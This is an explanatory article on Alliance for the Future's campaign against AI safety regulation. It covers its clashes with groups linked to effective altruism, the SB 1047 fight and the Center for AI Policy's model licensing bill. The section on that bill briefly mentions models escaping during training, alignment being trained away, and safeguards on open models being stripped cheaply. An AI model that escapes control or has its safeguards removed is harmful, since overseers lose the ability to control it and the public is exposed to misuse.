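# Alliance for the Future's attacks on AI policy groups linked to effective altruism

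## Who the Alliance for the Future is and whom it opposed

Alliance for the Future (AFTF) is a nonprofit in Washington, D.C., that a small group of technologists and writers launched in early 2024 to fight proposed restrictions on artificial intelligence. Its founders argued that a rich, well-connected movement was spreading panic about AI, and that the laws it wanted would stifle a useful technology or leave it in the hands of a few large firms. Their opponents, many of them connected with a philanthropic movement called effective altruism, answered that the most advanced AI systems could cause disasters on a very large scale and that no federal law required developers to guard against them.

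### The Alliance and its people

The founders announced the group in an article on the social network X. In its manifesto, Alliance for the Future warned of opponents ready to "strangle AI in its crib", promised to speak for ordinary users and builders of AI, and asked readers to donate to "a 501(c)4", a type of "social welfare" organisation under the US tax code. Unlike an ordinary charity, a 501(c)(3), a 501(c)(4) may lobby for or against bills without limit. This suits a group whose main business is stopping legislation. Donors get no tax deduction, and the group need not publish their names. Outsiders can therefore learn from AFTF's tax returns how much money it raised but not who gave it, which matters because the dispute was largely about other organisations' donors.

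Brian Chau, the founding executive director, studied pure mathematics and worked as a machine learning engineer before writing a newsletter on AI. The *About Us* page of Alliance for the Future (AFTF) lists the rest of the team. Perry Metzger, the chairman, is a computer scientist who runs an AI startup that has not yet made its work public. Jon Askonas, a board member, teaches politics at the Catholic University of America and is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank. The third board member, Guillaume Verdon, founded and heads Extropic, which makes AI hardware. AFTF also lists Van Lindberg, an intellectual property lawyer, as a distinguished scholar and Neil Siefring, a former senior House of Representatives staffer, as a senior fellow. Two of the three board members therefore run AI companies, which is relevant to the question of who stands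 to gain from a given policy.

AFTF lists Chau under "Alumni" as its former executive director and names no successor, so Metzger, the chairman, is the most senior person left. It is unclear how active the organisation still is.

In 2024, though, Chau was its public face. He appeared several times in Politico, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, endorsed him. *Alliance for the Future director Brian Chau has history of racist, sexist remarks*, an investigation by the AI policy newsletter Transformer, collected posts in which Chau called the United States a "Black Supremacist country" and described many young women as "literally undateable". Transformer published it while AFTF was campaigning against a California AI bill. Chau did not respond to Transformer's request for comment. The posts are relevant to AFTF's judgement in choosing a spokesman, but not to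 whether its objections to any particular bill were sound.

### The link to effective accelerationism

Verdon's seat on the board tied AFTF from the start to effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants AI and other technology developed as fast as possible. The name plays on "effective altruism" and on accelerationism, an older body of theory, associated with the British philosopher Nick Land, that welcomes faster technological and social change. Four pseudonymous writers began circulating the new term in a newsletter in May 2022. One of them posted as "Based Beff Jezos", whom Forbes identified as Verdon in December 2023.

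Followers of e/acc believe that unrestricted technological progress is the remedy for poverty, war and climate change. They are especially keen on artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most of what people can. They consider the risk of such a system escaping control negligible, and argue that even if it were not, many AI systems competing in a free market would contain it better than a government regulator could. They call people who disagree "doomers" (believers in an AI catastrophe) or "decels" (people who want to decelerate).

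The movement's founders base its policy on a physicist's theory that life arose because it is good at dissipating energy. They conclude that civilisation ought to spread and use ever more energy. Most of this would have stayed an internet curiosity if it had not attracted investors such as Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, who added "e/acc" to their social media profiles in 2023. By the end of that year, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had warned a defence conference against the movement's attitude.

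*An AI Agenda for a New Era*, a report from the centre-left think tank Third Way, calls e/acc a fringe movement but a politically potent one, because its followers treat accelerating progress both as a goal and as something that is happening anyway. The report finds the second claim hard to dispute, arguing that China would fill the gap if the United States chose to slow down. It calls regulation meant to slow AI down "a fool's errand", although it supports some government action. So part of what e/acc believes was taken seriously well beyond the movement, by people with no interest in its physics.

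Chau distanced AFTF somewhat from effective accelerationism (e/acc). When Politico asked him shortly after the launch whether AFTF was an e/acc nonprofit, he replied that e/acc was more than a set of policy positions and included views on the meaning of life and "the grand scale of humanity". He said he bore the movement no ill will, but that AFTF was more practical and much narrower in scope. He also said he might support, or at least not oppose, a new law that targeted bad actors and did negligible harm to the average user.

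The manifesto partly supports him, since it covers jobs, free speech, national security and open-source software and leaves out e/acc's cosmology. But it also quotes Andreessen near the top, and one of e/acc's founders helped to govern the group, so Transformer had reason to call AFTF and e/acc closely linked. AFTF probably adopted only the parts of e/acc that a congressional staffer might listen to.

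### Effective altruism and Open Philanthropy

Effective altruism (EA) took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers and donors in Oxford and the United States who tried to use evidence to work out where a given sum of money would do the most good. Bednets against malaria were an early favourite. Members commonly compare causes by how much is at stake, how few others are working on the problem, and how much extra money or effort could achieve.

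This method led some of them to AI. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that advanced AI kills all eight billion people alive. The expected toll is eight million deaths, and far higher if you also count the generations that would never be born. Until recently very few people worked on the problem, so an additional researcher or lobbyist seemed likely to make a difference. Critics object that nobody knows the probability, and that multiplying a tiny guess by an enormous number can justify almost anything. Many effective altruists give only to global health or animal welfare. Some of the best-known people who worry about AI, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, came to their views as AI researchers.

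Effective altruism was easy to attack by 2024. Its most famous donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Trump administration has since attacked the movement for promoting AI "doom", and that the administration's critics call this a distraction from growing public concern about the technology. AFTF was already making much the same charge against the movement two and a half years earlier, when it was a handful of people with a newsletter audience.

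Much of the money at issue came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It supports work on global health, farm animals and pandemics as well as AI. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, but was still called Open Philanthropy during the disputes of 2024.

*From effective altruists to MAGA*, an article in the conservative Washington Examiner, places Moskovitz within the EA movement and describes its adherents as often the loudest voices in debates about AI safety. This describes Moskovitz reasonably well, but it doesn't show that everyone who has taken his money is an effective altruist, or that every AI safety group has taken it. Effective altruism is a loose movement that anybody can join or leave, Open Philanthropy is a single institution with a budget, and the lobbying groups are separate organisations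 with their own backers. AFTF's depiction of one coordinated campaign depends on how closely the three are connected.

### The two centres

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), one of the groups on the safety side, is a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and tries to inform the public about the risks of AI. It is best known for a one-sentence statement from May 2023, signed by Hinton, Bengio and the heads of several leading AI companies, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored SB 1047, the 2024 California bill on the largest AI models that AFTF campaigned against. This was an open and official role, because a California bill's "sponsors" include outside organisations that propose it and argue for it. More recently, according to the Washington Examiner, the AI campaign Humans First grew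 out of a project that CAIS had set up.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was smaller and had a narrower focus, working in Washington to influence Congress. Its founders introduced it in August 2023 as a group that would build "stop button for AI" capacity in the US government, meaning a federal authority that could track advanced computer chips, license the most advanced systems and shut down development in a clear emergency. They said that many organisations were saving their ideas and influence for later, whereas CAIP would draft legislation and lobby for it immediately. They also planned to tell policymakers explicitly that they were motivated by fear of human extinction. That message made CAIP a natural opponent for the Alliance, which was founded to resist "escalating panic".

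Thomas Larsen was CAIP's first chief executive, with Jason Green-Lowe as legislative director and Jakub Kraus as chief operating officer. Green-Lowe later took over as executive director. He is a Harvard-trained lawyer who, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Jason Green-Lowe* page, had spent more than a decade working on product safety lawsuits and advising nonprofits on compliance. CAIP's initial funding came from private donors and Lightspeed Grants, a grantmaking programme.

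In a funding appeal in the spring of 2025, Green-Lowe wrote that four volunteers with no political experience had launched CAIP in June 2023. Much of that team had left soon after CAIP made its first professional hires the following winter. CAIP had not reached its full staff of ten until January 2025, and had averaged about six. Even so, it had held 406 meetings with congressional offices and put on 20 events. Three offices had accepted its edits to their draft bills, though none of those bills passed.

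Parts of the appeal support AFTF's description of its opponents. Green-Lowe wrote that he had been an effective altruist for 15 years, and he published the appeal on the movement's online forum. Kraus had done research for CAIS, and another CAIP employee had worked there. CAIP was also a 501(c)(4), so it had the same freedom as AFTF to lobby and to keep its donors' names private. But CAIP had only six to ten people and had to plead for money to cover its next month, which does not fit well with the manifesto's claim that the movement had "billions of dollars in backing".

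Green-Lowe warned that CAIP would have to shut down unless it found more money within 30 days, and it did not find enough. In mid-2025, Kraus told subscribers in *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the last regular issue of CAIP's newsletter, that the centre was "essentially closed for the foreseeable future" for lack of funding. He held out some hope that new donors might revive it or that a few small projects might continue. A former employee who later wrote about the closure treated it as final and called for someone to found a successor.

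### Why the quarrel broke out in 2024

People had argued for years about whether advanced AI might be dangerous, but few legislators had been worried. In the spring of 2023, warnings from Bengio and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, alarmed Congress. Green-Lowe thinks AI safety advocates wasted this opportunity because they had no concrete policy to offer and no network on Capitol Hill to push one.

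Proposals followed over the next twelve months. In September 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published a one-page framework for regulating AI, and on 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. In April CAIP published a complete draft law for Congress to adopt or borrow from, and four senators led by Mitt Romney released their own two-page framework. The texts differed widely in scope and legal force, but each was meant to place some duty on the developers of the most powerful models before any harm occurred. AFTF wanted the law to punish harmful acts, such as fraud committed with AI, rather than regulate the technology itself. It began work just as this disagreement was moving into specific bills with deadlines.

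By then reporters in Washington had also begun to trace Open Philanthropy's grants to think tanks and to a fellowship programme that placed AI specialists in government offices. Green-Lowe complained that the press used to treat his side as "a naive or corrupt pet project sponsored by billionaires with vested interests". He believed that CAIP had helped to change this by patiently getting to know journalists, but this portrayal was still common in early 2024, and AFTF adopted it.

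The timing also helped AFTF with conservatives. Google's Gemini model had just caused an uproar over what critics saw as political bias in its output. AFTF blamed federal policy, noting that Google's paper on the model mentioned Biden's executive order. For a Republican office with no settled view on whether AI might end the world, concern about political bias was a more familiar reason to distrust government oversight of AI.

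## The Alliance's case against AI safety regulation

### The manifesto's argument

In its launch manifesto, Alliance for the Future (AFTF) based its case on the claim that AI is "a process, not an object", meaning a set of statistical methods for turning information into an output such as an image or an email. One engineer could write the simplest of these methods in a night, while the most elaborate produce systems like ChatGPT. AFTF expected virtually every company to use AI within decades, and argued that a regulator with authority over "artificial intelligence" would therefore end up supervising the software, formulas and emails of the entire economy. It compared this to regulating statistics.

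The comparison works well against a law that covers AI in general, but much less well against one that covers only models above a very high threshold of cost or computing power. Few companies build such models, and a regulator can inspect those companies without inspecting every firm that runs a spam filter. A legislator might base the threshold on AFTF's own contrast between a night's work and a billion-dollar model.

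AFTF compared AI to ordinary software to support its preference for punishing harmful acts rather than the technology. If a criminal writes a C++ program to defraud somebody, the courts punish the criminal, and nobody proposes to punish other C++ programmers or the language's inventors. Fraud and identity theft are already crimes and would still be crimes if committed with AI. AFTF thought this approach was right as well as practical, because American justice holds individuals responsible for what they do and does not punish groups.

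Safety advocates answer that punishment comes too late for the harms that concern them. If someone uses an AI model to help make a biological weapon, prosecuting them cannot undo the deaths, and the threat of prosecution may not deter a person prepared to kill thousands. The company that built the model is usually best placed to find the danger beforehand. Existing law also goes further than AFTF's examples suggest. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, pointed out in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024) that California's Civil Code already requires AI developers to take reasonable care not to cause death, injury or property damage, and that people can already sue them.

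AFTF objected that new agencies and licences invite regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve established firms. It said "legacy players" have always tried to regulate newer competitors out of existence. A large company can absorb the cost of a licence application and a compliance department, which a new one often cannot afford. AFTF said it favoured regulation "with a scalpel, not a hammer", and likened its opponents' proposals to a wrecking ball.

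AFTF used nuclear power as its example of how long such a mistake can last. It argued that a crackdown becomes much harder to undo once it begins, so people who want to use AI should organise before any regulator exists. It overstated the example by listing nuclear energy among technologies that are "banned as a policy choice" in the United States, which has many working reactors. But new reactors do face a regulatory burden. The commentator Andrew Curran put the cost of getting a small reactor design through the federal regulator at about half a billion dollars, with a 12,000-page application. Wiener drew the opposite lesson from self-driving cars. He wrote that a single collision had destroyed trust in the company Cruise, which had to stop operating, and that basic precautions would protect the AI industry from a similar collapse.

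### Open source and free speech

AFTF also argued for open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may download, modify and redistribute. Training a large language model can cost tens of millions of dollars in hardware alone, but others can adapt an open model to many purposes without paying for that training again. Open models let engineers without money or a prestigious employer do serious work, and let outsiders find security flaws. AFTF wanted government to fund open-source organisations and encourage companies to release their models.

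AFTF quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that AI systems would become the repository of all human knowledge and that a few West Coast companies must not control them. AFTF expected AI to be built into almost all social media, and argued that whoever controls the models would therefore influence what people can say there. It asked legislators to keep the field open to competitors, to stop officials from using existing laws against "heterodox AI companies", and to oppose any law that would let the executive branch censor. It also warned that restrictions on "dual-use" models, which have both civilian and military applications, would lead to American deaths by weakening the private sector that the armed forces rely on.

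The open-source argument is the best part of the manifesto because it is about a real conflict. A developer that has released a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't recall them or monitor how people use them. Any law that holds the original developer responsible for later misuse therefore burdens open models more than closed ones, even if legislators have nothing against open source.

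### "Techno-nihilists"

In its manifesto, AFTF called its opponents "techno-nihilists" and compared them to those who had wanted to stop electricity, cars and vaccines. It described "highly-motivated, well-funded activists" proposing "dystopian measures" from established universities and think tanks, with billions of dollars behind them and connections in Washington, London and Brussels. The manifesto's prose does not name effective altruism or Open Philanthropy. Later, during the SB 1047 campaign, AFTF tied one of the bill's sponsors to particular donors.

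Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly AI newsletter and takes the risk of extinction from AI seriously, responded in its 55th issue in March 2024. He wrote that Chau was "only worried that other people are worried". He said the manifesto described its opponents "in highly bad faith" and did not consider any argument against its positions. He also found it less unfair than he had expected, and much better than a Marc Andreessen manifesto he had seen displayed beside it.

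Mowshowitz also mocked the appeal for donations, since Andreessen and his colleagues could pay for a campaign against regulation themselves. He pointed to an exchange between Chau and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky had asked how much AI companies and venture capital firms were spending on lobbying, and Chau replied with claims about the safety side's funding. Yudkowsky called those claims false, and Mowshowitz said Chau must have known they were.

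The complaint about missing arguments is fair as applied to the manifesto. In it, AFTF explains at length why people fear new technology, but never why an AI system more capable than its makers would be safe. AFTF did address one version of the worry in a paper, *Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing*. The paper responds to the fear that AI could speed up AI research until systems improved almost without limit in a matter of weeks, and specifically to the argument that even a 0.01% chance of this would justify concern. The prediction in the title has held up badly, but the paper does at least try to answer the other side's reasoning.

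### SB 1047: the claims and the text

In a call to action against SB 1047, quoted by Transformer, AFTF said the bill would create an "unaccountable Frontier Model Division" with "police powers", able to "throw model developers in jail for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research". Transformer called these claims false. Chau had also said that the legislature had "fast tracked" the bill, which Wiener denied, according to Transformer.

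The relevant draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) when this campaign began in the spring was the text of 16 April 2024. Before training a "covered model", a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a detailed safety protocol with tests for hazardous capabilities. These were abilities that would make it much easier to cause, for example, mass casualties with a biological or nuclear weapon, or $500 million of damage by cyberattack. The developer could not start training if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. A developer that could reasonably rule out any hazardous capability was exempt from most of these duties.

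Legislators amended the bill heavily over the summer. The table compares the April draft with the final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which went to the governor in September.

| | Text of 16 April 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| State body | Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models in the Government Operations Agency |
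| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, or similar performance | More than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, or a covered model fine-tuned for more than $10 million with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations |
| Developer's yearly report | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement to the Attorney General, without the perjury clause |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the model's development cost excluding labour, then 30% for later violations | 10% of the cost of the computing power, then 30%, and only after actual harm or an imminent threat |

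**Police powers.** The Frontier Model Division's job was to review developers' reports, publish summaries, issue guidance, charge fees to cover its costs and advise the Attorney General. It could not arrest anyone, search premises or bring a case, and only the Attorney General could sue. American lawyers use "police power" to mean a state's general authority to regulate for health and safety, but a reader who sees the phrase next to a threat of jail will not understand it that way.

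AFTF had better grounds for complaint in the April draft's requirement that developers "implement all covered guidance", including guidance from the Division itself. Safety protocols also had to meet any other criteria the Division stated. The Division, a small new office, could therefore have added to developers' legal duties without going back to the legislature. The final version only required developers to "consider" official guidance and industry best practice.

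Under SB 1047, developers could have gone to prison for lying in a signed certificate, but not for doing AI research. In his May letter, Wiener wrote that the bill's only criminal penalties were for perjury, which means intentionally lying to the government. The trade group Chamber of Progress replied in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that California punishes perjury with up to four years in prison and that developers would have to certify their work under that threat. The April draft protected a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption in good faith, provided it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it complied.

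Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) treats the "thoughtcrime" line as the most hyperbolic version of a wider misreading. A prosecutor would have had to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false, which is hard to do, so perjury charges are rare. Some critics still feared that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the perjury clause, a more modest worry than AFTF's. The legislature replaced the clause with ordinary civil liability, a change Brookings expected to make little practical difference.

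The claim that the bill was fast-tracked is wrong. Wiener published an outline in September 2023, five months before he introduced the bill, and legislators amended it at least nine times in 2024. The Senate passed it in May and the Assembly on 28 August, after committee hearings in both houses. This is an ordinary timetable for a California bill.

Opponents of SB 1047 commonly argued that it would crush small companies, which was the manifesto's theory of regulatory capture applied to a real bill. Wiener replied that the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train at the time. But the April draft set no minimum training cost, and it also covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. If that level of performance cost $100 million in 2024 and better methods later cut the cost to $10 million, a company spending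 $10 million would have had the same duties as Google.

Wiener acknowledged in his letter that some of these concerns were raised in good faith, and said he was considering changes to the definition. By June the bill had its $100 million floor. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then wrote in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that the bill's requirements were "not onerous" and that it created no state licensing regime. Wiener himself had rejected a licence requirement as too harsh. AFTF's objections to licensing apply much better to the law that the Center for AI Policy drafted for Congress.

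The largest firms also didn't behave as if the bill would protect them. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) listed Google, Meta and OpenAI among the bill's opponents, along with industry associations. This doesn't disprove the theory of capture, because a company can oppose a rule that would hurt its smaller rivals even more. But the bill exempted the smaller rivals, so the theory has little support in this case.

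AFTF had a stronger case on open source, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, shared its concern. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she objected that the bill would hold a model's original developer liable when somebody else misused it. She expected developers to respond by no longer releasing open models, on which many smaller companies depend.

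The fear that every downloaded model would need a "kill switch" was mostly mistaken, since the April draft limited the shutdown duty to copies within a person's custody or control. Looser wording in June revived the confusion, which the August amendments resolved. The duty to prevent misuse was harder to reconcile with open release. As Brookings noted, people can strip the safeguards from an open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might find that a company that released a dangerous model without restrictions had not taken reasonable care. Supporters of the bill could say that this was the intention, but the bill would still have affected open source.

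Transformer published its criticism of AFTF's claims in its investigation of Chau's remarks about race and women. Some of the remarks came from his writing on AI policy. In a post about deepfakes, he had called George Floyd, whom a police officer murdered in 2020, a "domestic abuser", which Transformer said was false. The remarks are relevant to Chau's credibility but not to what the bill said.

### The veto

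Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly that the bill picked out models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used. It would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the model handled sensitive data or critical decisions.

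Only part of this resembles AFTF's view that the law should focus on what people do with AI. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors, and said he disagreed with anyone who thought there was no problem to solve. He had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous 30 days. His complaint about small models could even support a broader law, which AFTF would have liked less than SB 1047. He did not mention police powers, prison or undue haste.

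AFTF responded to the veto with a notice headed "SB 1047 is Dead, Open Source AI Lives On" and stressed that the opposition had been bipartisan, naming the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and the California Republican Jay Obernolte. It is hard to say how much AFTF contributed, because some of the world's richest companies were lobbying for the same result. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, speaking for the sponsors, called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public’s safety" in a statement released by Senator Scott Wiener's office.

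### From one state bill to all of them

In 2025 AFTF moved from opposing a single state's bill to asking Congress to block such bills in every state through preemption, by which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The House of Representatives had included a temporary ban on new AI-specific state laws in its version of a large budget bill. In a letter to Senate leaders on 28 May, Alliance for the Future (2025) asked the Senate to keep the ban. Perry Metzger, the chairman, wrote that more than a thousand AI bills were pending in state legislatures, and that developers could not be expected to follow conflicting rules in every state. States could still enforce "technology-neutral" laws on matters such as consumer protection and civil rights.

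The exception for technology-neutral laws comes from the manifesto's principle of punishing the act and leaving the tool alone. The request for national standards is new. When the Senate dropped the provision, AFTF argued in *After Reconciliation* that large companies could afford to comply with fifty sets of rules but startups and nonprofit laboratories could not. It called for a national strategy with "baseline standards", and said nobody would expect each state to set its own rules for aviation safety or nuclear research. The federal government licenses people and equipment in both fields before any harm occurs, and AFTF had earlier cited nuclear power as a warning against regulation.

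The two sides were closer on preemption than this quarrel suggests. Wiener wrote in 2024 that he would be very happy to see binding federal legislation, even though it would most likely override his bill, and the final text of SB 1047 deferred to any federal law that preempted it. But AFTF wanted to stop the states first and give Congress "breathing room" to write a national standard, while Wiener wanted California to act until Congress did.

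President Trump later sent Congress recommendations for a national AI law. In *AFTF Applauds the National Policy Framework for AI*, Alliance for the Future praised the recommendations for dealing with "real harms, not speculative or imaginary ones" and promised to help get them through Congress.

California passed a frontier AI law in 2025, Wiener's SB 53. According to *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, an interview from that September, the bill concentrated on self-reporting and transparency, whereas SB 1047 would have made companies liable for harm their models caused. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and protected companies that made a false statement reasonably and in good faith. Anthropic, one of the developers the bill would regulate, supported it.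 Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 is the kind of AI-specific state law that AFTF wants Congress to override.

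## The dispute over the Center for AI Policy's model bill

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) wrote a model bill for Congress that, unlike SB 1047, would have required developers to get licences. This gave opponents of AI regulation a much better target. CAIP announced the bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, on 9 April. In its press release, CAIP (2024) argued that private companies "lack the right incentives" to deal fully with the risk, and that the government had to be able to intervene quickly in an emergency.

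CAIP had already posted the draft on 11 March, in *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), as the counterpart to one part of a 284-page action plan from the consultancy Gladstone AI. The bill had no sponsor in Congress, but Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's executive director, said at the launch that the group had held about 80 meetings about it on Capitol Hill.

### How the bill would have worked

CAIP proposed a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, under an Administrator whom the President would appoint and the Senate confirm. Its senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a leading AI laboratory in the previous three years, and could not lobby for three years after leaving. The agency would sort AI systems into four levels of concern:

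- **Low concern:** systems trained with fewer than 10²⁴ computing operations. Their developers had no duties towards the agency.
- **Medium concern:** systems trained with 10²⁴ operations or more. The developer had to register its training plan in advance and test the system every month.
- **High concern:** systems with at least one ability that could pose a major security risk, or with abilities at or very near the frontier of AI. If a medium-concern system scored 80% on any of a list of benchmarks (standard tests of ability), the developer had to stop training and report it. High-concern systems needed permits.
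- **Extremely high concern:** a level that the agency would define within 12 months, with conditions for deployment to follow within 30.

The model bill's medium-concern threshold was 10²⁴ training operations, a hundredth of the threshold in SB 1047. Scott Wiener assumed that training a model with 10²⁶ operations cost about $100 million in 2024. At the same cost per operation, training one with 10²⁴ would have cost about $1 million. Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the draft section by section in *RTFB*, thought CAIP had set the threshold too low.

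The bill set out four kinds of permit, for hardware, training, holding a model's weights and deployment. Each permit would cover one cluster of machines, system, set of weights or group of users, and a developer that made a substantial change would have to apply again. Existing systems were exempt. For each case, the agency would pick three human officials, called "AI Judges", at random. They would have 60 days to decide, with help from private technical evaluators, and could approve the application, attach conditions, ask for revisions or refuse. A developer could appeal to a board and then to the courts.

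The judges would score each application. For a training permit they would consider, among other things, whether the developer had a theory predicting what the system could do, a plan for halting if the prediction failed, and protection against the model escaping during training. For a deployment permit they would look for evidence that the system was "robustly aligned", meaning it would reliably behave as intended. They could also require insurance or an outside audit. CAIP left the passing score to the agency.

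The agency would also track high-performance AI chips, separately from the permit system. Developers would owe the public a duty of care and would often have to pay for harm even without proof of carelessness. If several parties had contributed to the harm, a victim could collect full damages from any of them. A developer could claim an honest mistake as a defense, but could not argue that its model was open source or that nobody could have foreseen the AI acting against its makers' intentions.

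The model bill would have made it a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison, to train a system after the agency had refused a permit. Defying an emergency order would also have been a felony. Using or improving a frontier model without ever applying for a permit would have been a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year in prison. Mowshowitz disliked this difference because it gave developers who expected a refusal an incentive not to apply.

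In an emergency, the President could suspend permits, seize model weights, cut off access to hardware or halt frontier AI work altogether. The emergency could last up to a year, or longer if Congress agreed.

### A weather model and an open model

Under the bill, a company that trained a weather-forecasting model with 10²² operations would have no obligations to the agency, because that is a hundredth of the medium-concern threshold.

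If a later version needed 2 × 10²⁴ operations, the company would have to register who was training the model, where, for what purpose and with how much computing power, and then test it monthly. A system that turns pressure readings into forecasts is unlikely to score 80% on tests meant to detect security risks, so it would probably stay at medium concern. If it did count as high-concern, the company could submit a fast-track form of less than two pages and pay no fee. CAIP listed weather forecasting among the uses that should qualify for the form, along with self-driving cars, fraud detection, search engines and several others. But the form is in the section on permits, so the company may still have had to run the monthly tests.

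Some people on the safety side thought this route too generous. Mowshowitz argued that the decision should depend on what a system can do, not on what its developer says it is for. He was particularly uneasy about image generators, which were also on the list. Jules Robins, the only person who answered his request for other readers, worried that a powerful model built for a narrow task could acquire broad abilities. For instance, a model might best predict supply and demand by forecasting much of what happens on Earth.

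The open model is a harder case. A startup trains a language model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, for perhaps $3 million, and plans to publish the weights. It registers and runs its monthly tests. If the model never reaches 80% on a listed benchmark, the startup can publish it without a permit, although the liability rules could still apply if someone were harmed. If the model reaches 80% in the fourth month, the startup has to stop training and apply for permits to continue, keep the weights and release them.

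A startup releasing an open-source model would pay no application fee, because CAIP exempted open-source projects. But the judges would ask how it planned to trace the model, keep it out of countries without adequate safety laws, stop later modifications from making it more dangerous, and shut it down if necessary. A startup can do none of this once anybody can download the weights. Users can also train away the model's alignment, so by Mowshowitz's count an open model fails five of the eight criteria for deployment. The criteria for holding weights are no easier to meet, since they include knowing customers' real identities and limiting access to people who have their own permits.

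CAIP did tell the judges to weigh the risks and benefits of open-source systems fairly, and to make "no automatic determinations". The startup might therefore have got its permit, but it could not have known beforehand how the judges would reconcile this instruction with the criteria. Mowshowitz, who thinks dangerous models should not be open at all, found the instruction laughable. He thought the criteria amounted to a ban on open weights above the high-concern line, and that CAIP should have admitted it. He seems to be right about the criteria, and an investor in the startup would have had to assume that the permit would be refused.

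### Chilson's attack and CAIP's reply

This is the conflict over open source that Alliance for the Future (AFTF) had warned about in its manifesto, but no statement by AFTF or Brian Chau on CAIP's bill seems to survive. AFTF lists research on California's SB 1047, preemption and a Commerce Department report about AI accountability, but nothing on this draft. Chau's one article for the libertarian magazine Reason was about SB 1047. AFTF came closest in its statement on the Commerce Department report, where it objected to "kitchen sink" regulation that makes as many interventions as possible without evidence that each will work. It could have made the same complaint about CAIP's combination of permits, chip tracking, liability and prison terms.

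The fullest published attack came from Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, who was not writing for AFTF. When the draft appeared, he called it the "most authoritarian piece of tech legislation" he had read in his career. He explained why in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, where he attributed CAIP's draft and SB 1047 to a radical faction within effective altruism. Green-Lowe replied in a letter to the editor, calling the article "deeply misleading" and disputing three of its points.

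Chilson had written that the agency would govern AI systems "from weather forecasting to weapons". Green-Lowe replied that the bill explicitly exempted weather models. Green-Lowe was much closer to the truth. CAIP had named weather forecasting as a use to let through, which readers would not have known from Chilson's description. However, a large enough weather model would still have had to register, and might have had to file the form.

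Chilson claimed that open-source projects would have to verify and track all their users and make sure that each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe called this false, and pointed to the fee exemption and the instruction to treat open-source projects fairly. The bill imposed no such duty on open-source projects in general, because low- and medium-concern models needed no permit. But Chilson was nearly right about high-concern models. The judges would have considered whether the developer knew who its customers were, and the phrase he quoted probably comes from a similar list of factors. The fee exemption and the fairness instruction would not have helped a developer that could not identify the people who downloaded its model.

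They also disagreed about how long the Administrator could act alone in an emergency. Chilson said the Administrator could stop the entire frontier AI industry for six months, whereas Green-Lowe said the emergency powers lapsed after two months without the President's approval. Even on Green-Lowe's account, one appointed official could have stopped an industry for two months, which he thought was a reasonable precaution. Mowshowitz, who also dislikes emergency powers, asked critics what they would want a President to do about an AI system that posed an imminent threat to the country, if not shut it down. Chilson did not address that question in his article.

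Green-Lowe's letter did not address most of the article. According to Chilson, it would have been a crime to "buy, sell, gift, receive, trade, or transport" a single covered chip without the right form. The agency would have been funded by its own fines and fees, which would have given it a reason to impose them. It could also have tightened its rules much more easily than it could loosen them. A court could not weaken a stricter definition without "clear and convincing evidence" that this would pose no major security risk, or that the Administrator had exceeded his authority. It is very hard to prove that something poses no risk, so a company would usually have had to argue that the Administrator had exceeded his authority.

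Chilson overstated one of these complaints by writing that CAIP's draft would exempt the Administrator from the Congressional Review Act. Under that law, a major new rule normally cannot take effect for 60 days, which gives Congress time to decide whether to cancel it. The draft would let the Administrator skip the wait when delay was dangerous, but Congress could still cancel the rule afterwards.

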